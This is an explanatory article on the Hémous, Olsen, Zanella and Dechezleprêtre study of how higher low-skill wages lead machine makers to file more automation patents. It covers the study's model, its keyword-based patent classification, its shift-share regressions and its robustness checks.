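# Do higher wages lead to more automation inventions? The patent study by Hémous, Olsen, Zanella and Dechezleprêtre

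## The question and the theory behind it

Induced automation innovation is the invention of new labor-replacing technology in response to higher labor costs. Economists have long expected it, since a machine that does a worker's job is worth more when the worker's wage is higher, but they had little evidence from the firms that do the inventing. David Hémous, Morten Olsen, Carlo Zanella and Antoine Dechezleprêtre provide such evidence in *Induced Automation Innovation* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025). They find that when a machine maker's customers face 1% higher low-skill wages, the maker files about 2 to 5% more patents on automation machinery but no more patents on other machinery.

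"Low-skill wages" here means the hourly labor costs of workers without a high-school diploma, and "high-skill wages" means those of workers with a college degree. The 2-to-5 figure is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. With an elasticity of 3, a group of firms that files 100 automation patents a year would file about 103 after a 1% wage rise. The answer matters for policies such as the minimum wage, because a law that raises pay today may also lead some years later to machines that nobody would otherwise have invented.

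*Induced Automation Innovation* (Hémous, Olsen and colleagues, June 2024 manuscript) measures invention by counting patents. A patent gives its holder the exclusive right to exploit an invention commercially in one country for a limited time. An inventor who wants protection in Germany, Japan and the United States has to file in all three, and pay for lawyers, fees and perhaps translators each time. Firms therefore file only where they expect a market worth protecting. The paper cites research showing that the average invention is patented in only two countries.

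One invention can produce many patent applications, so the authors group its applications into a patent family, count the family once, and date it by the first application. They keep only families with applications in at least two countries, which screens out many inventions of little value. An application counts even if no office has granted it. The Japanese office, for example, grants a patent only after an examination, which applicants often don't request until someone challenges their rights. To distinguish automation from other machinery, the authors use keywords in patent texts and the technology codes that patent offices assign.

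### From *Automating Labor* to the published article

The project joined two lines of earlier work. Dechezleprêtre, now at the OECD, and Hémous, at the University of Zurich, had worked with Philippe Aghion and others on a 2016 study of carmakers, which found that higher gas prices led firms to invent more clean technology and less dirty technology. Hémous and Olsen, who is at the University of Copenhagen, had meanwhile built a theory of growth in which wages drive automation. The patent study uses the carmaker study's method to test the central mechanism of that theory, with wages in place of gas prices. Zanella, the fourth author, was at Zurich when the project began and has since moved to Swiss Life Asset Managers.

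The first draft, *Automating Labor* (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2019), is dated March 2019 and labeled "preliminary and incomplete". It covered 40 countries and estimated the elasticity at between 1 and 2.2. By December the team had added a country and a study of Germany's Hartz reforms, a package of labor-market measures from the early 2000s, and Hémous, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2019) reported an elasticity between 2 and 4. *Automating labor* (Dechezleprêtre, Hemous and colleagues, 2020) gave the same range. In April 2021, Dechezleprêtre, Hemous and colleagues (2021) retitled the paper *Induced automation* and reported a wider range of 2 to 5, which has not changed since.

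Later changes were mostly to the causal argument. *Induced Automation*, the November 2021 draft (Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2021), covered 3,341 firms and still included a theoretical model in the main text. In August 2022, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues (2022) moved the model to an appendix, cut the sample to 3,236 firms and added a test with minimum wages. They also rebuilt the causal argument on new econometric work about shift-share designs, which combine changes common to each country with each firm's fixed exposure to those countries. That draft's abstract is almost word for word the one the journal printed in 2025.

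The effect had the same sign in every version of the paper, but its estimated size grew, and the bottom of the published range is close to the top of the first one. In 2019 the authors thought that high-skill wages reduced automation by less than low-skill wages raised it, but by 2024 they found effects of similar size. Because the estimates changed between versions, readers can trust the direction of the effect more than any single number.

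### Why expensive labor should attract inventors

The idea goes back to John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932). *Essays in the theory of endogenous technical change* summarizes its premise that when one factor of production becomes relatively more expensive, a firm directs its technical efforts toward saving on that factor. Economists call this induced innovation. The premise needs an argument to support it, because a dollar saved on energy is worth as much to a firm as a dollar saved on payroll, so it isn't obvious why a firm with a high wage bill should look for labor-saving inventions in particular.

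Directed technical change, the modern version of the theory, holds that inventors respond to what they can earn, so prices and market sizes determine which kinds of technology get invented, as well as how much. Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed technical change*, distinguished a price effect, which encourages inventions that work with scarce factors, from a market size effect, which favors inventions that work with abundant factors because more users means more sales. The strength of each effect depends on how easily one factor can substitute for another. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu also used the framework to discuss why a large wage push, like the one in continental Europe in the 1970s, may shift invention toward capital.

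Automation technology takes the place of workers instead of working alongside them. Hémous and Olsen (2022), in *The Rise of the Machines*, built a growth model around this. Inventors in the model can either automate, which replaces low-skill workers with machines, or create new products. In an earlier version of the paper, Hémous and Olsen explained that new products raise the demand for both kinds of labor, while machines replace low-skill workers and complement high-skill ones. At first low-skill wages are low, few inventors automate, and inequality stays constant. As low-skill wages rise, automation makes up a growing share of all invention. This raises the skill premium (the high-skill wage divided by the low-skill wage) and lowers labor's share of income. With parameters set to fit the US economy, the model reproduces the paths of the skill premium, the labor share and labor productivity.

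The mechanism depends on how strongly inventors respond to wages. A model can fit past data and still get that response wrong, in which case its forecasts of what a wage policy would do will also be wrong. The patent study tries to estimate the size of that response, and Acemoglu has already used its estimates to calibrate a model of his own.

### Inventing a machine and buying one

Most earlier evidence concerned adoption, a firm's decision to use existing technology. For example, Hémous and colleagues cite Ethan Lewis, who found that US manufacturing plants adopted less automation where immigration had increased the supply of low-skill workers. They also cite Haichao Fan, Yichuan Hu and Lixin Tang, who found that higher minimum wages led Chinese firms to install industrial robots.

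A wage rise can increase adoption of an existing machine only until every firm that finds it newly worth buying has bought it. In a hypothetical case, a wage rise makes a packing robot worth buying for 500 factories. Some buy at once and others wait, but once all 500 have the robot, the wage rise causes no more purchases. Now suppose the same wage rise leads an engineer to design a better gripper. Other engineers can use the gripper in robots that sort fruit or load trucks, and their designs become the starting point for further ones. A shock to invention can therefore build on itself through knowledge spillovers, the effect of other inventors' past patents on a firm's own rate of invention.

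Shortly after a wage rise, factories automate almost entirely with machines that have already been invented. In the medium run, the authors argue, the flow of new inventions largely determines how much automation firms adopt, and later still the outcome also depends on spillovers. A study of adoption alone could therefore miss most of the effect after the first years.

The firm that invents automation technology also tends to be different from the one that pays the wages. In the University of Zurich's release about the article, *Rising Wages Drive Innovation in Automation Technology*, Hémous describes firms investing in automation innovation to reduce their own production costs. That can happen, and the theory covers it if we treat the firm's own factories as the customers. But the typical inventor in the study is a large equipment maker that sells abroad. Siemens, the biggest, earned only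 14% of its revenue in Germany in 2018. Such a firm needs to know how much its customers pay for labor.

### A model of the machine maker

An appendix to the 2024 manuscript turns this reasoning into a small model. The economy makes one final good out of many intermediate inputs, and each input needs some high-skill labor plus a second ingredient. Low-skill workers can always provide that ingredient. If somebody has invented a machine for the input, the machine can provide it too, with the help of further high-skill workers who program and maintain it. Leaving out a scaling constant, the amount of the second ingredient is

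$$\gamma\, l + \alpha\, x^{\nu} h^{1-\nu},$$

where $l$ is low-skill labor, $\gamma$ its productivity, $x$ the number of machines and $h$ the high-skill labor that goes with them. The switch $\alpha$ equals 1 if the machine exists and 0 if it does not, and $\nu$, between 0 and 1, governs the mix of machines and skilled labor.

A machine costs one unit of the final good to make, and its inventor is the only seller. The real competition comes from low-skill workers. If the machine and its operators cost more than the workers who could do the same job, nobody buys it. So the inventor charges the highest price $p$ at which the customer is still willing to switch, which satisfies

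$$w_H^{\nu}\, p^{1-\nu} = \frac{w_L}{\gamma},$$

with $w_L$ and $w_H$ as the low-skill and high-skill wages. Solving for $p$ and subtracting the cost of production gives the inventor's profit:

$$\pi = \nu\beta Y\left[1-\left(\frac{\gamma}{w_L}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\nu}} w_H^{\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}}\right].$$

Here $Y$ is total output and $\beta$ is the share of spending that goes to the second ingredient. If the bracket is negative, the machine cannot compete and profit is zero. (The manuscript gives machines the exponent $\nu$ in production but $1-\nu$ in the price condition, apparently a slip. Swapping the two changes none of the directions below, and at $\nu = 0.5$ it changes nothing at all.)

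The theory answers the question about Hicks's premise by linking wages to the inventor's profit. The wage of the worker a machine would replace limits how much a customer will pay for the machine, so a higher low-skill wage raises the inventor's profit margin. A higher high-skill wage lowers it, because the customer has to pay the machine's operators and has less left for the machine itself.

In an invented example with $\nu = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and both wages equal to 2, the bracket is $1 - w_H/w_L^2 = 0.5$, so the inventor keeps half of the machine's price as profit.

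| Invented case | $w_L$ | $w_H$ | Highest price | Profit share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Low-skill wage up 10% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.42 | 0.59 |
| High-skill wage up 10% | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.82 | 0.45 |
| Both up 10% | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.20 | 0.55 |

With total output unchanged, the 10% rise in the low-skill wage increases profit by about 17%, while the same rise in the high-skill wage reduces it by 10%. If both wages rise together, profit still grows because the machine costs no more to make.

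Profit then has to turn into inventions. A would-be inventor chooses a probability of success, $\lambda$, and pays $\theta\lambda^{\psi+1}Y/(\psi+1)$ for it, where $\theta$ sets the general cost of research and $\psi$ how steeply that cost climbs. The best choice is

$$\lambda = \left(\frac{\pi}{\theta Y}\right)^{1/\psi}.$$

The 17% gain in profit produces 17% more inventions if $\psi$ is 1, and about 38% more if $\psi$ is 0.5. The theory predicts the direction of the effect but not its size, so the authors need data to estimate it. A higher low-skill wage also makes machines competitive for some inputs where they previously were not, so inventors start working on jobs they used to ignore.

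The formula divides the low-skill wage by the workers' productivity. If low-skill workers become 10% more productive and earn 10% more, $w_L/\gamma$ doesn't change, and the inventor gains nothing from the wage rise. An empirical test therefore has to separate wage rises that make labor more expensive relative to what it produces from those that only reflect higher productivity.

The appendix also covers machines that replace nobody, such as pumps, which it calls "Hicks" machines. An inventor who improves such a machine by a factor $\mu$ can charge a markup of $\mu$ and earns $(1-1/\mu)\,\delta Y$, where $\delta$ is the share of spending that goes to these machines. Neither wage appears in this expression, so the reward for a better pump, as a share of output, is the same whether wages are high or low. A boom that made firms invent more of everything would raise both kinds of patent, while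 higher wages should raise only automation patents. The complete absence of a wage effect depends on the paper's Cobb-Douglas production function, which keeps $\delta$ fixed whatever happens to wages. Under a more flexible function, customers might spend more or less on ordinary machines as labor costs changed, so a small response in other machinery patents would not by itself count against the theory.

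## How the authors identify automation patents

To test the model's prediction, Hémous and colleagues had to separate automation patents from patents on other machinery. Patents on some technologies, such as fossil-fuel engines, are easy to find by their classification codes. No existing group of codes covers automation in machinery, so the researchers built one.

They count an invention as automation if it is part of a piece of equipment and lets that equipment replace workers in some task. Inventions that only make a machine more reliable, cheaper to build or more energy-efficient don't count.

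### From technology codes to automation patents

The authors first divided machinery into technology categories. They included four fields (machine tools, handling, textile and paper machines, and other special machines), took out weapons, and added a few codes such as the one for postal sorting. Technology codes form a hierarchy. B25 covers hand tools, workshop equipment and manipulators, B25J covers only manipulators, and B25J13 covers only their controls. The categories include 983 codes as detailed as B25J13, which the authors call six-digit codes. Combinations of codes can also be informative, so they added 1,100 pairs of broader four-digit codes, such as manipulators with machine tools, and 25 pairings of a four-digit code with the codes for control (G05) or computing (G06).

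Next they chose keywords. To limit their own discretion, they took most from two earlier studies of factory technology, one by Mark Doms, Timothy Dunne and Kenneth Troske and one by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. These include "robot", "numerical control" (machine tools that follow a program), "computer-aided design" and "flexible manufacturing". They added "automation", "3D printing" and "labor", the last because patents that mention labor are usually for inventions that save it.

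Many of these words are misleading by themselves. A search for words starting with "automat" also finds automatic transmissions. Such words count only if they appear at least five times, or at least twice in the same sentence as a word like "machine", "warehouse" or "weaving". Surgical robots don't count. The authors chose these rules after trying many variations and looking at the resulting patents, so the rules depend partly on their judgment.

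The third step was to measure how common the keywords are in each category $t$. The authors used the English texts of 267,997 machinery applications at the European Patent Office, filed between 1978 and 2018, and computed

$$s(t)=\frac{\text{texts in category } t \text{ with at least one keyword}}{\text{all texts in category } t}.$$

This share is 18% for the median six-digit code, but above 80% for a few. The authors set one cut-off at 0.40, the 90th percentile of the six-digit codes, and a stricter one at 0.48, the 95th percentile. The two versions of the measure are named auto90 and auto95 after these percentiles. The choice of 0.48 is a convention, since nothing in particular changes at that value. Fifty six-digit codes pass the stricter cut-off, along with 63 pairs and 15 of the 25 pairings with control or computing.

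Finally, the authors applied the list to PATSTAT, a database that covers nearly all the world's patents but does not contain their texts. A patent family counts as automation if at least one of its categories is above the cut-off. Among families with applications in at least two countries, 61,497 from 1997 to 2011 count as auto95 and 104,886 as auto90.

### Why they classify categories instead of single patents

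The authors classify patents with a list of codes instead of searching each one for the keywords, partly because they lack most of the texts. Their data contain about 549,000 families of machinery patents from 1997 to 2011 with applications in at least two countries, and only about 82,000 of these families have a European application with an English description. The codes also work for the rest, and other researchers can apply them to future patents without reading any text.

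The wording of a single patent is weak evidence that it involves automation. Two engineers can describe the same machine with or without the word "automatic", and a patent on something else may happen to mention a robot. But if more than half of the patents in a category contain such words, the category very likely has to do with automation.

Code B65G1 covers the storage of articles in warehouses, and 58% of the 1,064 European patent texts filed under it contain a keyword. The authors give two examples of storage cabinets with this code. One patent has "automatic" and "storing" in the same sentence and mentions a robot elsewhere. The other describes a similar labor-saving cabinet without using any of the keywords. Both count as auto95 because of their code, though a text search would miss the second.

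| Code | What it covers | European texts | Keyword share | Passes 0.48? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B25J5 | Manipulators on wheels or carriages | 504 | 0.91 | Yes |
| A01J7 | Accessories for milking machines | 395 | 0.77 | Yes |
| B65G1 | Storage in warehouses | 1,064 | 0.58 | Yes |
| B23P6 | Repairing or reconditioning objects | 613 | 0.26 | No |
| B66D3 | Portable hoists and hauling devices | 215 | 0.13 | No |

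Hoists (B66D3) are at the other end of the scale, with a keyword in only 13% of texts. The authors judge that these devices do not replace workers in new tasks. One of their examples of a machinery patent that isn't automation is a winch that raises and lowers people, which helps workers do their jobs. Milking equipment is near the top of the table, which may be less expected. One patent in that category describes a robotic arm that disinfects cows' teats after milking, so a farmhand doesn't have to.

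This method mislabels patents that are unusual for their category. An ordinary shelf filed under B65G1 would count as automation, and an unusually sophisticated hoist might not. If such errors are unrelated to wages, they make automation patents and other machinery patents look more alike than they are. That would make it harder to detect the difference in wage effects that the authors report, so the errors are unlikely to have created it.

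The list of categories hardly depends on the period the texts come from. When the authors computed the keyword shares separately for the earlier and later halves of their texts, the correlation between the two sets was 0.85. If they had used only the texts from 1978 to 1997, 83% of the auto95 patents would still have that label, and if they had used only those from 1998 to 2017, 90% would.

Automation patents (auto95) fell from 9.4% of machinery patents in 1985 to 7.5% in 1994, then rose to 19.1% by 2015. Since the authors use the same list of categories for every year, the rise means that inventors filed a larger share of their machinery patents in those categories, and it can't come from engineers using the word "robot" more freely. Japanese applicants had the highest automation share in the 1980s, and German applicants have had it since the 2000s.

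### Rival ways to recognize automation

In *Benign Effects of Automation*, Mann and Püttmann (2023) instead used an algorithm to classify patents individually. They trained it on 560 US patents they had labeled by hand, then applied it to all 5 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2014. The algorithm uses 623 word stems, of which "automat" is the most informative. By this measure, automation patents rose from 23% of all US patents in 1976 to 59% in 2014.

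Hémous and colleagues compared their classification with Mann and Püttmann's on 737,711 US machinery patents. Mann and Püttmann label 29.8% of these patents as automation, while 9.4% meet the stricter auto95 definition. Of the auto95 patents, 70% also count as automation for Mann and Püttmann. Some of the other 30% are probably classification errors, because Mann and Püttmann's algorithm misses 17% of the automation patents in its own training sample.

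The sharpest disagreements are over elevators and printers. Mann and Püttmann label 97% of the patents in one category of elevator controls as automation, while auto95 includes only 1%. They define automation as a device that carries out a process without human intervention, and an elevator control does that. But improving an elevator no longer replaces a worker. Printing machines are similar, and Mann and Püttmann themselves name the printer as a device that need not automate an existing human task. By contrast, auto95 includes all patents on gripping heads for robots, but Mann and Püttmann count only half of them, partly because they exclude inventions that are minor parts of a machine.

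Each definition suits its study's question. Mann and Püttmann wanted to know how automation affects employment, so they avoided assuming the answer in their definition. They found that automation raised local employment, and that the entire increase came from services. A study of whether wages lead to labor-replacing inventions needs the narrower definition, because including elevator patents would dilute the effect.

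Hémous and colleagues also argue that hand labeling is hard to do consistently, and that patents often describe how an invention works without saying what it is for. The second point is a problem for *Robots and the Origin of Their Labour-Saving Impact* (Montobbio, Staccioli and colleagues, 2020). That paper searches robot patents for explicit labor-saving language, so it misses robots whose inventors never mention the workers they replace.

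Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, instead matched patents to the jobs they affect by comparing patent texts with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. This requires no keywords and shows which workers are exposed. But a patent can closely match an occupation's tasks either because the invention does the work itself or because it requires skills that the current workers lack, in which case new workers replace them. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) later measured labor-saving and labor-augmenting technology separately in *Technology and Labor Displacement*. They found that exposure to the labor-saving kind reduced the earnings of both blue-collar and white-collar workers.

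David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller likewise link patents to the occupations they automate and the ones they augment, and show that one invention can do both. Hémous and colleagues can study how inventors respond to low-skill and high-skill wages, but their auto95 classification doesn't link patents to occupations, so they can't test whether welders' pay has a larger effect on inventors than packers' pay.

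Their method also requires a set of technologies that everyone already recognizes as automation, so they apply it only to machinery. This excludes software that does the work of office clerks. Extending keywords to such technologies may be difficult. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review that describes the auto95 method among other patent measures, warns that keywords alone can miss relevant AI patents and pick up unrelated ones.

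More recent work combines codes and text in other ways. *The "Gold Rush" in AI and Robotics Patenting Activity* (2026) uses an initial search to find robot patents and then searches each patent family for AI terms. This method labels every family but relies on the wording of single patents, which Hémous and colleagues wanted to avoid.

Language models may offer a better way to classify individual patents, since they can apply a concept that has no patent code. *Large Language Model Consensus and Corpus-Adaptive Topic Modeling* (2026) has three models classify each patent separately and uses the majority result, because one model can be consistently wrong. The models can still share the same errors, so majority voting does not replace human checking. Such a model might well distinguish the shelf from the robotic cabinet, but it would need the text of both patents, which PATSTAT does not contain.

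### A check against US industries

If auto95 patents describe machines that replace workers, industries that use more of these machines should have less routine work. Hémous and colleagues tested this with US data from 1980 to 1998. They followed a 2003 study by Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, who had found that routine tasks declined more in industries that adopted computers faster.

Patents don't list the industries that will use the machine, so the authors had to infer them. They matched technology codes to the industries of the US companies that held the patents, then used a 1997 table of equipment purchases to see which industries bought from those inventors. For each of 133 industries they computed automation's share of the machinery patents it uses. The average is 7.5%, and the range runs from 4.2% for bowling alleys and pool halls to 11% for car repair shops. They then estimated

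$$\Delta T_j=\beta_0+\beta_C\,\Delta C_j+\beta_a\,aut_j+\varepsilon_j,$$

where $\Delta T_j$ is the change in routine tasks in industry $j$, $\Delta C_j$ the change in computer use and $aut_j$ the automation share. They also controlled for whether the industry was in manufacturing and ran similar regressions for other outcomes.

| Outcome | Industries | Difference with a 1-point higher automation share | Average change |
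|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive tasks (centiles per decade) | 133 | −1.4 | −2.5 |
| Routine manual tasks (centiles per decade) | 133 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| College graduates per other worker | 133 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Labor share, manufacturing (percentage points) | 56 | −1.3 | −9.3 |

A centile here is one step in the 1960 ranking of industries by how much of a given task their workers did. One percentage point is a large difference in the automation share, since the standard deviation across industries is 1.3 points. Machinery can reduce "routine cognitive" work because, in these data, it includes inspection and keeping to exact tolerances, which metalworkers do a lot and machines can take over.

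The results for routine tasks are the most precise. The link with the skill mix is significant only at the 10% level, and it weakens when the authors count only patents filed in at least two countries. In manufacturing, industries with a higher automation share also lost more jobs, especially low-skill ones, but the authors found no significant link between automation share and total employment across the whole economy.

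These results are correlations, because the use of automation did not vary randomly across industries. An industry that was losing routine jobs to foreign competition, for example, might also have bought more automated equipment to survive. The timing doesn't show which came first, because the patents and the changes in tasks come from the same years, and the table of equipment purchases dates from near the end of that period. Causation could even run from the labor market to the patents, as the theory of induced automation predicts. The regressions are better read as a check on the classification. The pattern is encouraging for that purpose, because a measure that picked up machinery at random would not be expected to correlate with the decline of routine work.

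## Evidence from wages in 41 countries

Hémous and colleagues estimate the wages that each machine maker's customers pay from hourly labor costs in 41 countries and from where the firm sought patents in the past. They don't know which factories buy a given firm's machines, or what those factories pay. A firm that patented mostly in Germany probably sells there, so the wages its customers pay should follow German wages.

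### Estimating what customers pay

The wage data cover manufacturing from 1995 to 2009. Data for 40 countries come from the World Input-Output Database, and data for Switzerland come from the Swiss statistical office. The authors adjusted wages for local producer prices and converted them to dollars at 1995 exchange rates. The hourly low-skill wage rose from $11.57 to $13.67 in the United States and from $19.92 to $42.16 in Sweden. The skill premium rose from 2.46 to 3.02 in the United States but fell from 1.73 to 1.33 in Sweden.

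Each firm also needs an exposure weight for each country, meaning that country's fixed share in the firm's market. The authors started with $\tilde\kappa_{i,c}$, the fraction of firm $i$'s machinery patents from 1971 to 1994 that it protected in country $c$, leaving out patents that no other inventor cited. They then adjusted for the size of the economy:

$$\kappa_{i,c}=\frac{\tilde\kappa_{i,c}\,GDP_c^{0.35}}{\sum_{c'}\tilde\kappa_{i,c'}\,GDP_{c'}^{0.35}}.$$

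The exponent is below 1 because a big market also attracts more competitors, so sales per firm grow more slowly than the market. The value 0.35 comes from a study of French exporters. The customers' wage is then a weighted average of national wages,

$$w_{J,i,t}=\sum_c \kappa_{i,c}\,w_{J,c,t},$$

where $J$ stands for low-skill or high-skill and $t$ for the year. This is a shift-share design: the shifts are national wage changes, and the shares are weights that stay fixed from before the study period, so a firm can't change its measured wage by moving into new markets.

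Suppose a firm has 30% of its exposure in country A, and low-skill workers earn $20 an hour everywhere. If the wage in A rises 10% to $22, the firm's measure rises 3%, from $20 to $20.60. With an elasticity of 3, the firm would file about 9% more automation patents. The measure for a rival that sells nothing in A would not change, and the study relies on such differences between firms. The 3% figure depends on equal wage levels. If workers in A had started at $40, the same 10% rise would raise the measure by 4.6%.

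The authors assume that a firm's old patents show where it sells. When they compared patent weights with machinery exports by country, the two moved almost one for one. The match is looser for the wage movements used in the regressions. After removing fixed differences between countries and between years, a 1% difference in the export-based foreign wage went with a 0.56% difference in the patent-based one. Random errors in the weights would normally make the estimated elasticity too small.

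### The regression

The sample contains 3,236 firms. Each filed at least one automation patent (auto95) from 1997 to 2011 and had patents in at least two countries before 1995. Together they account for 53.5% of the automation patents that the authors counted worldwide in those years. The median firm filed two in the whole period, while Siemens filed 1,781.

In most years most firms filed none, so the authors used a Poisson regression, which suits counts with many zeros. In simplified form, the expected number of automation patents is

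$$E(PAT_{i,t})=\exp\left(\beta_L \ln w_{L,i,t-2}+\beta_H \ln w_{H,i,t-2}+\beta_X X_{i,t-2}+\delta_i+\delta_{j,t}+\delta_{c,t}\right).$$

Wages enter as logarithms, so $\beta_L$ and $\beta_H$ are elasticities. Wages are measured two years before the patents because research takes time to produce an application. Inventors should care about future wages but have to judge them from current ones.

The three $\delta$ terms are fixed effects, which remove differences that could distort the result. The firm effect $\delta_i$ gives each firm its own baseline, to account for some firms always patenting more than others. The industry-year effect $\delta_{j,t}$ absorbs anything that affected a whole industry in one year, such as a worldwide slump in electronics. The country-year effect $\delta_{c,t}$ does the same for all firms with the same home country, which the authors define as the country with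 the largest exposure weight. With all three, the regression in effect compares German firms, for example, with other German firms whose foreign customers are in different countries.

The controls $X$ include the business cycle in the customers' countries. Some versions add GDP per capita or labor productivity, to separate wage rises from the productivity gains that would cancel the wage rises' effect on inventors. The authors also control for each firm's stock of past patents and for knowledge spillovers from the countries where its inventors work.

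Firm and industry-year effects remove most of the variation in wages. The remaining variation in the low-skill wage has a standard deviation of about 3%, so the estimates rely on fairly small differences between firms.

### The main elasticities

| Customers' wages | Country-year effects | Low-skill elasticity | High-skill elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | No | 2.7 to 3.6 | −1.6 to −2.6 |
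| All countries | Yes | 2.2 to 3.6 | −1.9 to −2.8 |
| Foreign only | Yes | 4.2 to 5.3 | −2.9 to −4.5 |

Each range covers three estimates with different controls. The last row uses only wages outside the home country, scaled to keep the coefficients comparable. All nine low-skill estimates are significant at the 5% level. One sentence in the June 2024 manuscript mistakenly describes the high-skill effect as positive, but all nine high-skill coefficients are negative, as the theory predicts.

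The individual estimates are imprecise. The largest, 5.3, has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.2 to 8.4, and the interval for the smallest runs from 0.3 to 4.2.

Low-skill and high-skill wages have effects of similar size and opposite sign, so their ratio matters most. When the authors replaced both wages with the inverse skill premium, they found elasticities of 2.4 to 2.7 for all wages and 4.2 to 4.4 for foreign ones. Raising all pay equally might have a much smaller effect. Adding the low-skill and high-skill coefficients in each version gives totals from −0.6 to 2.4, so the effect of a general wage rise remains unclear. The low-skill estimates also partly reflect middle-skill wages, because the two move together so closely (a correlation of 0.94).

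A firm also files about 0.6 to 1.4% more automation patents if its inventors work where the stock of such patents is 1% larger. The firm's own stock has a small negative effect on how many it files.

### Other machinery patents by the same firms

To test whether the effect is specific to automation, the authors ran the same regressions on the firms' machinery patents that did not meet even the looser auto90 definition. For the 2,848 firms with such patents, the nine elasticities for low-skill wages ranged from 0.3 to 1.7, and only one was significant, at the 10% level.

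These estimates are too imprecise to support the conclusion in Hémous and colleagues' published abstract that higher low-skill wages don't increase other machinery innovation. In one foreign-wage version, the elasticity for other machinery is 1.7, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 4.9. The elasticity for automation is 5.3. If the two estimates were independent, their difference of 3.6 would have a standard error of about 2.3, which is too large to rule out a true difference of zero.

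A further test covers every firm that filed other machinery patents. The elasticity for all wages is 0.7 without country-year effects (about 10,000 firms) and 0.2 with them (about 8,900 firms). Both 95% intervals end below 2, so a response as large as the main automation estimates looks unlikely. The intervals for foreign wages are still wide.

The other test again used automation patents as the outcome, but controlled for the number of other machinery patents the firm filed that year. The low-skill elasticity stayed between 2.0 and 2.6 for all wages and between 4.7 and 5.0 for foreign wages. In one version, the outcome is in effect the ratio of automation to other machinery patents, and the estimates are 2.0 and 2.6 for all wages and 5.0 for foreign wages, all significant. This is good evidence that wages shift the mix of inventions toward automation. It doesn't rule out that wages also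 affect other machinery patents, and therefore the control itself.

### Could something else explain the link?

The authors rely on work by Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel, who showed that a shift-share design can identify a causal effect if the shifts are as good as random given the controls, even if the weights are not. That helps here because firms choose their markets, and other events in those markets could also affect their inventions.

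**Domestic shocks.** A German tax reform could change German wages and also make research cheaper for German firms. Country-year effects remove such shocks, and the foreign-wage versions leave out home wages. When the authors defined a firm's home country by the location of its headquarters or most of its inventors, instead of by its largest market, the foreign elasticity fell from 4.2–5.3 to 2.4–3.3. The effect remained positive, but the top of the published 2-to-5 range depends on how home is defined.

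**Demand shifts.** A boom abroad could raise wages and machine sales together. But an ordinary boom would raise both low-skill and high-skill wages, so it could not easily explain why the two have opposite effects. A boom in industries that employ many low-skill workers is harder to rule out, so the authors controlled for the size of manufacturing in the customers' countries, then for a version weighted toward industries with a high low-skill share of labor costs. The low-skill elasticity stayed between 2.2 and 3.2 for all wages and between 4.1 and 5.6 for foreign wages. These controls can't capture a shift within a single industry. The effect also remained after adding controls for offshoring, interest rates or wages where the firm's inventors work.

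A technology shock, such as a wave of automation abroad, could widen the skill premium and also change the competition that machine makers face. Countries with more patents in recent years, in automation and in other fields, did have higher skill premiums. With controls for patents from the previous three years in the customers' countries, the elasticity was 2.6 without country-year effects, 2.1 with them, and 6.9 for foreign wages.

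**Reverse causality**, in which new machines change wages, would probably make the measured elasticity too small, because machines that replace low-skill workers should push those workers' wages down. The authors also tested whether future wages were associated with today's patents. High-skill wages up to two years ahead were, which could be because firms anticipate them or because wages change slowly. Wages further ahead had no significant association, and the effect of low-skill wages was largest at the two-year lag.

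The data cover 41 countries over 15 years, or 615 country-years, but contain few independent shocks. The United States, Germany and Japan make up 58% of the average firm's exposure, and wages change so slowly that the authors count each country as only about three separate observations. Firms with similar markets may also share unmeasured shocks, which can make ordinary standard errors too small.

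To deal with this, the authors gave each country the complete economic history of a randomly drawn country, so that Germany might get Canada's wages, and reran the regressions. They repeated this 4,000 times. The false wages produced elasticities centered on zero, and fewer than 1% of the random draws gave results as extreme as the real foreign-wage estimates (p < 0.01). The evidence was weaker for all wages with country-year effects, with p-values of 0.12, 0.09 and 0.02.

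A second set of 4,000 draws kept the true wages but swapped exposure weights among firms from the same country, so Siemens might get Bosch's weights. All nine real low-skill estimates had p-values of 0.013 or less. The result also held when the largest markets were left out one at a time, with foreign elasticities ranging from 3.6 (without France) to 5.7 (without the United States).

These checks make the obvious alternatives less likely, but the authors still reach their causal conclusion largely by elimination. They reason that if demand and technology don't explain the foreign wage changes, regulation and labor supply probably do. The regressions don't show why a particular wage rose.

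### Where the results are weaker

The effect isn't visible in every kind of automation. Using foreign wages, the authors found elasticities of 6.7 and 7.5 for two definitions of robot patents. For numerical control, they found 1.7 under the strict definition and −1.6 under the looser one. Neither numerical control estimate is statistically significant, and the strict sample has only 508 firms, so these estimates are compatible with a large effect or none.

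The results also depend on the choice of regression. The authors tried a linear model with a transformed patent count that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but allows zeros. When they entered low-skill and high-skill wages separately, the low-skill effect was not significant in the full sample, but it was significant among firms with at least two automation patents. The inverse skill premium was significant even in the full sample.

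Regressions on five-year changes follow the same pattern. With country-year effects, the coefficient on low-skill wages was not significant for all firms together, but it was significant for firms with two or more patents. The authors attribute this to the erratic behavior of one-time inventors and to how the transformation treats small counts. Their explanation is plausible, but it means the evidence is mainly about firms that invent automation repeatedly.

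### Other studies of labor costs and automation

No earlier study estimated the same elasticity, so the authors derived rough equivalents from two other studies. Ethan Lewis measured how immigration changed relative wages and the number of automation technologies in US plants. The plants in his data had an average of 3.09 such technologies. A fall of 0.03 in the ratio of low-skill to middle-skill workers goes with 0.23 more technologies per plant and a 2% rise in the inverse skill premium, which gives an elasticity of 3.6.

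Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied aging, which makes blue-collar workers scarcer. Dividing its effect on technology by its effect on blue-collar wages gives 3.9 for robot adoption and 1.5 for robotics patents. These ratios are crude because the technology figures come from comparisons between countries and the wage figure comes from US local labor markets. Both numbers within the 2-to-5 range are for adoption, and the only one for invention, 1.5, is below it.

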